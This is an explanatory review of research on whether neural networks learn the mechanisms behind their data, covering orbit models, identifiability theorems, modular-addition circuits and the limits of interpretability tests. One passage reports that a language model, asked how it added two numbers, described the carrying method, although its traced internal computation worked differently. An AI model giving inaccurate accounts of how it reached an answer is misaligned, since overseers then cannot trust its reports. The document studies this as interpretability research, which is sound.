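They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear probe to its activations. The probe recovered the inverse-square relation, even in systems outside the training range. In some tests, probe readings correlated above 0.90 with the true quantity, while adapting the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. Fine-tuning had greatly changed the orbit model's deeper layers, discarding quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relying on constants such as mass.

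Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues found that the original model predicted badly and that probes recovered little information from it. But after full fine-tuning, the model predicted the energy accurately, because fine-tuning had taught it the task.

The 2025 study contains further evidence that the scores depend on how the model is adapted. When the same Othello transformer was fine-tuned on ten examples instead of 100, its score for respecting state rose from 0.70 to 0.86, and its score for distinguishing state fell from 0.62 to 0.36. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85.

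Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on more natural tasks, such as judging whether a board held more black discs or more white ones. The transformer already trained on Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. It also did better on two other questions about the board. Yet the randomly initialized network had scored at least as well on both measures of the inductive bias probe. Training on moves had clearly given the transformer something useful about the board that these measures did not capture.

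The objection has limits. A linear probe is trained on the correct forces, and finding a quantity this way does not prove that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues tested what a model does when given a new task, which is how people often use pretrained models. If ordinary fine-tuning destroys a useful representation, the user still gets wrong forces. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how the model adapts under a particular fine-tuning recipe, but weaker evidence about what the original network contained.

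In a smaller experiment, the researchers put examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning. They gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and about 2% of the forces, and asked them to predict the rest. Most predictions were poor. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognise the problem as well as solve it.

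### Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the orbit result in the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token. Each token starts with a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data that intervals 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours.

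In the trained model, the best linear map from these lists to the true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86, and it turned a circular orbit into a blurred cloud. Liu and colleagues argue that a network cannot compute gravity if it cannot recover distance. This argument is suggestive but incomplete, because the model's accurate predictions show that later layers could use the tokens well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the spatial information might also be stored in a nonlinear form.

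Experiments on a simpler oscillating system supported the idea that the tokens matter. The error of the spatial map, measured as 1 − R², scaled roughly as V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of intervals and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals made the error about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data divided it by about 2.2.

Using the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the problem, but small errors then grow as the model feeds its predictions back into itself. Liu and colleagues added noise to the past positions during training so that the model learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With this change and suitable settings, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens.

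Even so, the model did not settle on Newton's method. What it learned depended on how many past positions it could use:

| Past positions available | Force readable | Ellipse readable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |
| 100 | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |

With a long history, the network appears to fit an ellipse (the lengths of the orbit's two axes and a vector that gives its direction and shape) to the whole path and continue along it, as Kepler did. It appears to calculate the local pull, as Newton did, when it has only two positions. The long-history model also predicted more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its greater resistance to noise. Choosing the model with the lowest error would therefore have selected the one in which the force was harder to find.

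The simulated system was simpler than the original, with a single planet and a star whose gravitational strength, GM, was always 1. Two positions show where a planet is and roughly how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the star attracts it. In the original data, the stars' masses differed by up to a factor of ten, so a model there would need at least a third position to measure the acceleration.

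### When is the ellipse the wrong mechanism?

For one planet and one fixed star, Kepler's description is exact. The planet follows an ellipse with the star at one focus, and the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Newton's law gives the same position at every moment, so no observation of an undisturbed orbit can distinguish between them.

Newton's method may not be closer to how the data were generated. Liu and colleagues generated their orbits by calculating the acceleration and moving the planet in small steps, but Vafa and colleagues generated theirs by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on a known ellipse at any time. A network that fitted ellipses would have matched the program behind that second data set more closely than one that calculated forces. Calling the ellipse-fitting network wrong would have to mean that it differs from the mechanism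 of real planets, or that it would fail on some new problem.

A sudden push is such a problem. Suppose a planet circles a star with GM = 1 at distance 1 and speed 1, and a rocket raises its speed by 10%. Newton's rule needs only the new velocity to give the new orbit, which reaches a distance of 1.53. Just after the push, an ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would still be almost entirely the old circle. A network that relied on such a fit would predict wrongly until it had enough new positions, unless it had learned to ignore the old ones.

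The other method, continuing the observed orbit, works better when the star's mass changes. If GM is 2, a planet circling at distance 1 moves at speed √2. A network that has learned the pull for GM = 1 would calculate only half the true acceleration, which is too weak to hold a planet at that speed, so it would predict that the planet escapes. Continuing the observed circle at the observed speed would give the right answer. A force could be read out of the short-history network, but its two input positions did not contain enough information to show that the strength of gravity had changed.

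Neither network would be adequate for two stars, because neither has an input for the second. Newton's law still extends to this case, because the pulls of the two stars can be added. Midway between two equal stars, the pulls cancel. Two ellipses can't be added in a corresponding way. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but their experiments compare the two networks only on ordinary orbits.

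## Do networks that predict equally well work alike inside?

Liu and colleagues' two orbit networks learned to encode different quantities, which is not surprising because one used two past positions and the other used a hundred. A theorem proves that networks with the same inputs agree more closely in the last layer before the output, but it applies only when their predictions match exactly.

### Exactly equal predictions

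A typical language model turns the context x into a list of m numbers f(x), called the embedding. Each token y has its own list g(y), the unembedding. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives the token's score, or logit, and the model converts the scores into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Dividing by the probability of a reference token y₀ removes the sum, so

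f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] = log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x).

If two models make the same predictions, the right side is the same for both. Taking m different tokens gives m linear equations for the m entries of f(x). Let L be the matrix whose columns are the differences g(y) − g(y₀) for these tokens, and let L′ and f′ belong to the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if L is invertible,

f(x) = Af′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

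The same matrix A works for every context. For example, doubling the first entry of every embedding and halving the first entry of every unembedding would not change any prediction.

Roeder and colleagues proved this result in 2021 under a diversity condition, which requires both the embeddings and the differences between unembeddings to span all m dimensions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 easily has enough tokens to meet this condition, since it has about 50,000 and representations have thousands of entries at most. The two models may differ in depth and architecture, as long as they share the same tokens and the same m. The theorem relates the models only to each other, not to the hidden variables behind the data, which the data often leave undetermined.

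*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal m. Suppose embeddings have three entries, but every token's unembedding has the same third entry. The third entry of f(x) then adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on the probabilities, so a model could store anything there. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models with equal predictions still agree, up to an invertible linear map, on the parts of their representations that affect the probabilities. The other parts can differ in any way.

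This matters for the linear patterns that researchers often find in language models. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part of the vectors that affects the scores, the two differences are parallel exactly when the log odds between the first two words are a fixed multiple of the log odds between the other two, in every context. This condition depends only on the predictions, so either all models with those predictions have the pattern or none do. Under similar conditions, a linear probe can read the answer to a question such as whether a text is in English from either all of these models or none of them. Models with the same predictions need not share patterns in the part that does not affect the scores.

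### Almost equal predictions

Two separately trained models never match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their embeddings.

For example, two networks might sort pictures into four kinds, A, B, C and D, using two-dimensional embeddings. In the first network, the unembeddings of A, B, C and D point east, north, west and south, and all have length ρ. Each picture's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as the unembedding of its correct label. The second network swaps the directions of B and C for both unembeddings and embeddings. Each embedding still points in the same direction as the correct unembedding, so both networks give the correct answer the same probability. They differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong answers. For a picture of kind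 A, the first network gives C the lowest probability, whereas the second gives B the lowest.

The KL divergence between the two networks is

ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ)).

The KL divergence between the two networks' predictions is 0.13 nats when ρ is 3 and 0.0005 nats when ρ is 10, because longer unembeddings leave less probability for the wrong answers. Changing ρ doesn't move the embeddings. No linear map takes the first network's embeddings to the second's, because linear maps send opposite vectors to opposite vectors, and A is opposite C in the first network but opposite B in the second. A linear probe can separate A and B from C and D in the first network but not in the second, where the segment from A to B crosses the segment from C to D.

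The general proof uses the same two steps, permuting the unembeddings and then lengthening them. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of models built this way, increasing the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings are linearly related, never rose above 0.001. If every input has only one correct label, the cross-entropy of both models can also be arbitrarily close to zero.

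This happens because KL divergence weights each log ratio by the probability of the answer, so the ratio between two nearly impossible answers barely affects the divergence. The exact theorem relies on those ratios as much as on any others. In language, too, only a few next tokens are usually plausible, and the remaining tens of thousands contribute little to the loss.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They trained one architecture repeatedly, with two-dimensional embeddings. In one run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another, between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55, so a similar loss does not imply similar representations. The KL divergence between these two networks was more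 than 1.1 nats, so their predictions were far from equal and the pair does not test the theorem about small KL divergence.

If two models' predictions are close enough by a stricter measure, their representations must be similar. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how much the difference between two models' rescaled log-probabilities varies across inputs and labels. Unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. In the simulated pair, this distance stayed near 1.32 as the KL divergence approached zero. If the distance is at most ε and the representations have m dimensions, their dissimilarity, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2mε. For two dimensions, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.25, but the CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55.

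Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, on an artificial task with points in a plane. As width increased, the distance between two networks' predictions fell on average and varied less from pair to pair, and the networks' representations became more alike. No theorem yet explains this, so it appears to be an inductive bias of wide networks.

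*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same group, uses a simpler distance, the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits. A small KL divergence does limit this distance if neither model gives any token a probability below some threshold τ. The squared distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so that factor is at least 23 million. Even with a KL divergence of 0.001 nats, the bound would allow a squared distance of more than 23,000.

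The same study tested the consequences for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. On an artificial data set, students trained to minimise KL divergence were as accurate as their teachers, at 99.9%, but their mean canonical correlation with them was only 0.58. The correlation was 0.999 for students trained to match the logits. On pictures of birds, the teachers' embeddings linearly encoded attributes such as crest colour. Linear classifiers recovered these attributes from the KL-trained students with an accuracy only slightly above the 3% expected from guessing, but did far better on the logit-trained students. The logit-trained students also had a lower KL divergence from their teachers on both data sets, so part of their advantage may come from imitating the teacher better overall.

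### Two ways to add on a clock

These theorems cover only the last layer. To compare whole computations, researchers often use modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and described two ways the networks solved the task.

Both start by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, the number 10 sits at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 sits at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1).

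The Clock solution adds the angles. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of the number 1. Since the network works with coordinates, it needs the rules for the cosine and sine of a sum:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866,

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The point (0.866, 0.5) lies at 30 degrees. This method has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's, which attention makes possible.

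The Pizza solution instead averages the two points, which gives (0.25, 0.067), a point inside the circle at 15 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, at either 15 or 195 degrees. Doubling either angle gives the direction of the answer, 30 degrees. A network can approximately double an angle t with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Here the first coordinate becomes 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.095 for the second. This point is at about 27 degrees, closer to 1 than to any other number. The method uses only sums and absolute values, which ordinary network layers compute easily.

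Averaging fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with different steps. On a circle with step 17, for example, 0 and 1 are 17 places apart. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and with six it made no errors.

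Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero, where every position receives the same fixed weight, to its normal level. Weak attention led to the Pizza solution and strong attention to the Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock, which the researchers explain by saying that width makes the ordinary layers more capable but gives attention less benefit. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Many fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and no more than 12% of the deeper ones did.

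### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one add modulo 12 by adding modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. To find 10 + 3 modulo 12, first add modulo 3, which gives 1 + 0 = 1, and then modulo 4, which gives 2 + 3 = 5, or 1. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases is 1.

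Since 59 is prime, it cannot be split in this way, but a network can do something similar with circles. On the circle with step 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, because 7 × 17 = 119 is one more than twice 59. A unit that responds to part of this circle is active when the answer lies in a group such as c − 7, c and c + 7. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. It contains numbers that are close together on the circle, whereas each group in the exact theorem contains the numbers with the same remainder.

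One circle hardly separates the right answer from its neighbours. If each candidate's score is the cosine of its angle from the right answer, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.994. The other two main circles in the Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues have steps 3 and 44. Adding their scores raises the right answer's total to 3, while no wrong answer totals more than 1.94. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number that trained networks used grew in the same way.

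McCracken and colleagues also replaced the units of trained networks with the simple waves that their theory predicts. The networks usually stayed accurate, including Clock and Pizza architectures and plain networks without attention. When trained to add modulo 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use circles that correspond to exact remainders. These results are good evidence for the shared pattern. They compare the pattern to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of connections. Programmers can implement this method with different data structures, and the resulting programs carry out the same algorithm even though their machine code differs.

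In a second paper from this group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the distinction between Clock and Pizza. They examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type. In both, the inputs to the units after attention formed a filled disc for each circle, as the Pizza solution predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed nearly the same pattern under both kinds of attention. The researchers conclude that the Clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally. Networks that received the two numbers' embeddings side by side, rather than added together, kept both angles separate and formed a torus, the surface of a ring. A torus can be flattened into the disc, so the researchers treat the two shapes as members of one family.

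The two types of network still differ measurably. Zhong and colleagues calculated how the scores respond to small changes in the embeddings of the first and second number. The two responses had a similarity of 99% in their Pizza network and 33% in their Clock network. When they kept only one circle, the Pizza network failed completely for certain differences between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

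Whether two networks have the same mechanism therefore depends on the level of description. The abstract algorithm is enough to predict how many circles a network will use for a larger modulus, but predicting which sums it will get wrong after damage requires the more detailed account. More abstract descriptions are also easier to satisfy. The approximate remainder theorem specifies that several circles together identify the answer, but not how the network computes its position on each one.

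### The same skull from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that differ much more. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the software altered the weights and connections of the chosen pictures' networks to produce the next generation. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

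Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce pictures that look identical. Each picture shows its network's output for every pixel, so testing on more pixels would not distinguish the networks.

Each unit inside these networks also gives a value for every pixel, so it can be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the face's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, most units show irregular patches, and the face becomes symmetric only at the output.

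Changing a single weight also shows the difference. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, while the rest of the face stays intact. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and almost always breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because it stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

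The trained network might only look disordered because it holds the same orderly features in a different basis, the kind of difference that the identifiability theorem treats as harmless. To test this, Kumar and colleagues examined the main directions of variation in each layer and also changed the weights in random directions. Still, only the evolved skull varied in meaningful ways.

The difference plausibly comes from how the networks were produced. Picbreeder's visitors chose among altered copies in every generation, which favoured networks whose pictures stayed recognisable when their weights changed. Gradient descent towards one fixed picture does not favour such networks. The detailed evidence covers only three pictures, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that every use of gradient descent produces fractured representations.

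Kumar and colleagues' evidence for language models is much weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but always gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. It may have used separate mechanisms to add different objects, but a single mechanism that some words disrupt would produce the same errors. The researchers acknowledge that such errors can disappear in larger models, but argue that the separate mechanisms may remain inside.

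Two papers from November 2026 extend this idea. *Are UFOs Real?* trains networks with an additional, learned loss that rewards regular patterns like those in the Picbreeder networks. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* links this kind of organisation to keeping old abilities while learning new ones.

### Do representations converge as models grow?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite with their Platonic representation hypothesis, that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture or learn from different kinds of data. One reason they suggest is that training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them.

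In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) tested this explanation with the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Transformers received only code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, not the coordinates. The seven tasks included finding how far apart two cities are and whether two lines between cities cross.

Models trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, while a task about angles produced a curved surface. Park compared pairs of models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each model relates the same inputs to one another and equals 1 if the two arrangements differ only by rotation, reflection and scale. Models trained on two or three tasks were much more alike than models trained on one, even when they had no task in common. In the later layers,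 their average CKA levelled off at about 0.85. Good performance alone did not produce this similarity, because the single-task models were also accurate, except those trained on the line-crossing task, which failed to learn it.

Park then took a model trained on all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. The model could use the new cities in the other tasks if it had learned about them through angles, but if it had learned about them through distances, it could use them only for distances. Fine-tuning on distances together with another task often gave worse results than fine-tuning on the other task alone. When fine-tuning included distances, a linear probe trained on the old cities also placed the new ones with errors nearly ten times as large as when it didn't. A model trained on the new cities from the start placed them as accurately as any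 others, so their location was not the problem.

So gradient descent will not necessarily use an orderly map inside a network to store new facts. The trained skull has a related weakness, since it loses its symmetry when its network's weights are changed. Park's models are small and share one architecture, and he describes the link between the distance task and poor adaptation as a correlation with an unknown cause.

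Researchers disagree about how much large models converge. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that greater width or depth can raise similarity scores even without real agreement. To correct for this, they randomly shuffled which inputs correspond in the two models and measured how high scores could get by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall arrangement disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours, though not on the distances between them.

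Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the trend, because it applies to the highest score among many pairs of layers. They consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in scale and also compare different properties.

Two networks can give inputs the same close neighbours and still differ greatly in other ways. In the example with four kinds of picture, each picture's nearest neighbours in both networks are others of its own kind, so a comparison of close neighbours would show perfect agreement. But the two networks place different kinds opposite each other, and a probe that separates A and B from C and D works in only one of them.

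## Can interpretability methods establish which mechanism a network uses?

Mechanistic interpretability aims to describe what a network computes. Researchers need such descriptions to compare the mechanisms of two networks, but the descriptions can be wrong. A claim that a network has found the true mechanism can therefore fail because the network computes something different from the process that generated its data, or because researchers have misdescribed what the network computes.

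Suppose someone claims that a network trained on orbits calculates forces. The claim is wrong if the network fits ellipses instead. Even if the claim is right, the network's mechanism differs from that of a program that generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation.

### Arithmetic without carrying

The textbook method of addition works column by column and carries a 1 whenever a column's sum exceeds 9. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its activation on another prompt and measures how the output changes.

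In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feedforward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When researchers replaced the activations of all other components with averages, the remaining circuit (the part of the network said to carry out the behaviour) kept 96% of the model's performance on their measure. About 200 neurons (1.5% of the total) in each of the later layers were enough.

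Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. If a second neuron raised the scores of answers ending in 8 and a third raised the scores of answers below 165, only 158 would get a higher score from all three. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to such patterns. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

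The test for a match was fairly lenient, since it required only about 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron and those that fit the pattern. The conclusion also depends on describing the model neuron by neuron. In modular addition, McCracken and colleagues found that units favouring overlapping groups of answers can together carry out a single algorithm.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model produced a description of the textbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

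The traced method is a hypothesis about the original model, because Lindsey and colleagues traced a "replacement model" that imitates the original's feedforward layers with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. The replacement reproduces the original imperfectly, and it uses the original's attention patterns without explaining them. They report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

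Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested their hypotheses by intervening on the original model. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the trace showed an intermediate step representing Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, but it does not exclude other routes to the answer. They also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside that step.

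### Information that a network may not use

A successful linear probe provides weaker evidence than such an intervention. Consider a small network that computes the XOR of two bits, A and B, with three hidden units. Unit u is 1 if at least one bit is 1, unit v is 1 if both are, and unit w is a copy of A. The network outputs 1 if u − v is 1, and 0 otherwise. A probe can read A perfectly from w, but changing w does not affect the output because the two are not connected.

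This is why the Othello researchers both read and changed the board encoded in their network's activations. The same approach has been less successful for carrying digits in addition. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained linear probes on Olmo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, decoded the carries at every layer, and then tried to change them.

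In 23 + 45 = 68, for example, a carry into the tens column would change only the tens digit, making the answer 78. Dalton chose problems in which changing a carry should likewise alter exactly one digit. Pushing the activations along the directions found by the probes did not control the carries correctly. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap between two problems gave the predicted answer for one of 64 pairs in an early version of the model and eight of 64 in the final version. Copying whole activations from the other problem, at a layer and positions chosen beforehand, never gave the predicted answer.

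These failures do not prove that the model ignores the carries. Dalton points out that the model might store them in a distributed or nonlinear form, or that the interventions might have been in the wrong place.

### Two tests on an XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether standard interpretability tests can single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and check each one. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

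In one research strategy, researchers first find a circuit and then interpret it. To test a circuit, they delete every neuron and connection outside it and run what remains. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs. In the network with units u, v and w, deleting w leaves a circuit with zero error. Deleting v as well leaves a circuit that outputs 1 for the input 11, so the error is 1/4.

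To interpret a circuit, Méloux and colleagues assigned each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR. This requires a boundary between the neuron's activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. The interpretation is consistent if every neuron behaves like its gate on the network's actual inputs.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. Its standard test is the interchange intervention:

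1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activation said to hold a variable.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but insert the recorded activation.
3. Make the same substitution in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs.

For the algorithm "A OR B, but not both", the candidate for A OR B is u. If the base is 00 and the source is 01, giving u its source value means the network has u = 1 and v = 0, so it outputs 1. The matching change in the algorithm sets A OR B to 1 and leaves A AND B at 0, so the algorithm also outputs 1. Two bits give four possible inputs and 16 pairs of base and source. The network and the algorithm agree for all 16, so u's interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the outputs agree, is 1.

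The test can also reject a claim, such as the claim that v holds A and the network later compares it with B. For the base 00 and the source 10, the claimed algorithm gives 1, because A has become 1 and B is still 0. But v is 0 for both inputs, so the network still outputs 0.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

In their XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found many explanations that passed these tests perfectly:

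| Question | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the network computes XOR? | Zero circuit error | 85 circuits |
| What does a circuit compute? | Consistent logic gates | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average |
| Which algorithm does the network use? | Interchange accuracy of 1 | Both of the algorithms tested |
| Where is the algorithm in the network? | Interchange accuracy of 1 | 159 placements for the two algorithms |

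The circuits alone gave 45,543 interpretations. The researchers published more detail on a second XOR network, which shows how such counts arise. It had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, including 24 for a single small circuit.

Interpretations differ partly because they use different boundaries. In the circuit with 24 interpretations, a boundary of 0.777 for one neuron separates the input 11 from the other three inputs. A boundary of 0.987 for the same neuron separates 01 and 10 from the other two, so the neuron already holds the final answer. Both boundaries are consistent with all of the circuit's behavior.

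Other interpretations differ only on combinations of neuron values that never occur. In the same circuit, one first-layer neuron can be interpreted as outputting 0 only for the input 11, and another as outputting 1 only for 00. No input makes the first neuron 0 and the second 1. A later neuron can therefore be interpreted either as computing the OR of these two or as copying the first, because OR and copying give different results only for that combination.

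The interchange test was much more selective. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR on the second network, and only four passed, with a total of 12 placements. All four combine A OR B with A AND B, or the negations of these. Two are the same formula rewritten by a rule of logic, and the other two add a redundant step. There is therefore less ambiguity about this network's algorithm than the count suggests, although the algorithm's location is still unclear.

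The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The researchers undercounted because they skipped the larger circuits.

Méloux and colleagues stopped training at losses from 0.1 down to 0.000001. The lowest losses slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed but did not significantly change the number of placements per algorithm. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

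### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

The interchange test for u swaps a whole neuron. In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap one of these coordinates and map the result back. An algorithm that passes this test under some alignment map is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for interpretability research and warns against "just-so" stories that have no connection to a model's internal workings.

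Most researchers use linear alignment maps, but the definition does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs give different activations at every layer;
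- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

The XOR task shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer holds only the two raw bits, so its activation is one of four points. A flexible map can look up each point and write A OR B into a new coordinate. When a researcher changes that coordinate, the inverse map can look up an activation that makes the later layers give whatever output the algorithm requires. Activations are real numbers, so there are always unused points for combinations that no input produces. The alignment is therefore perfect even though the map computes A OR B and the layer does not.

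Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In their language task, two people appear in a text and one gives something to the other. After "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", the answer is "Anna". The algorithm's one internal variable records the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

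The scores of linear maps followed the models' abilities more closely and came near perfect only after full training. But these scores sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so linear maps too may have learned part of the task.

### Many circuits in one language model

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might behave differently from their small networks. Several 2026 studies found that circuits in language models are not unique either.

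In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the task with the two names, penalising each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the correct name above the other in every case. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit, close to the overlap expected by chance.

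This criterion is weak because a circuit only has to give the correct name a higher probability than the other one. With a different search method, circuits that had to match the full model's probabilities for all words overlapped by at least 34%, compared with as little as 6% for circuits trained only on the task. Some of the variety therefore comes from requiring circuits to reproduce very little of the model's behaviour.

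Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models on a copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. Connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

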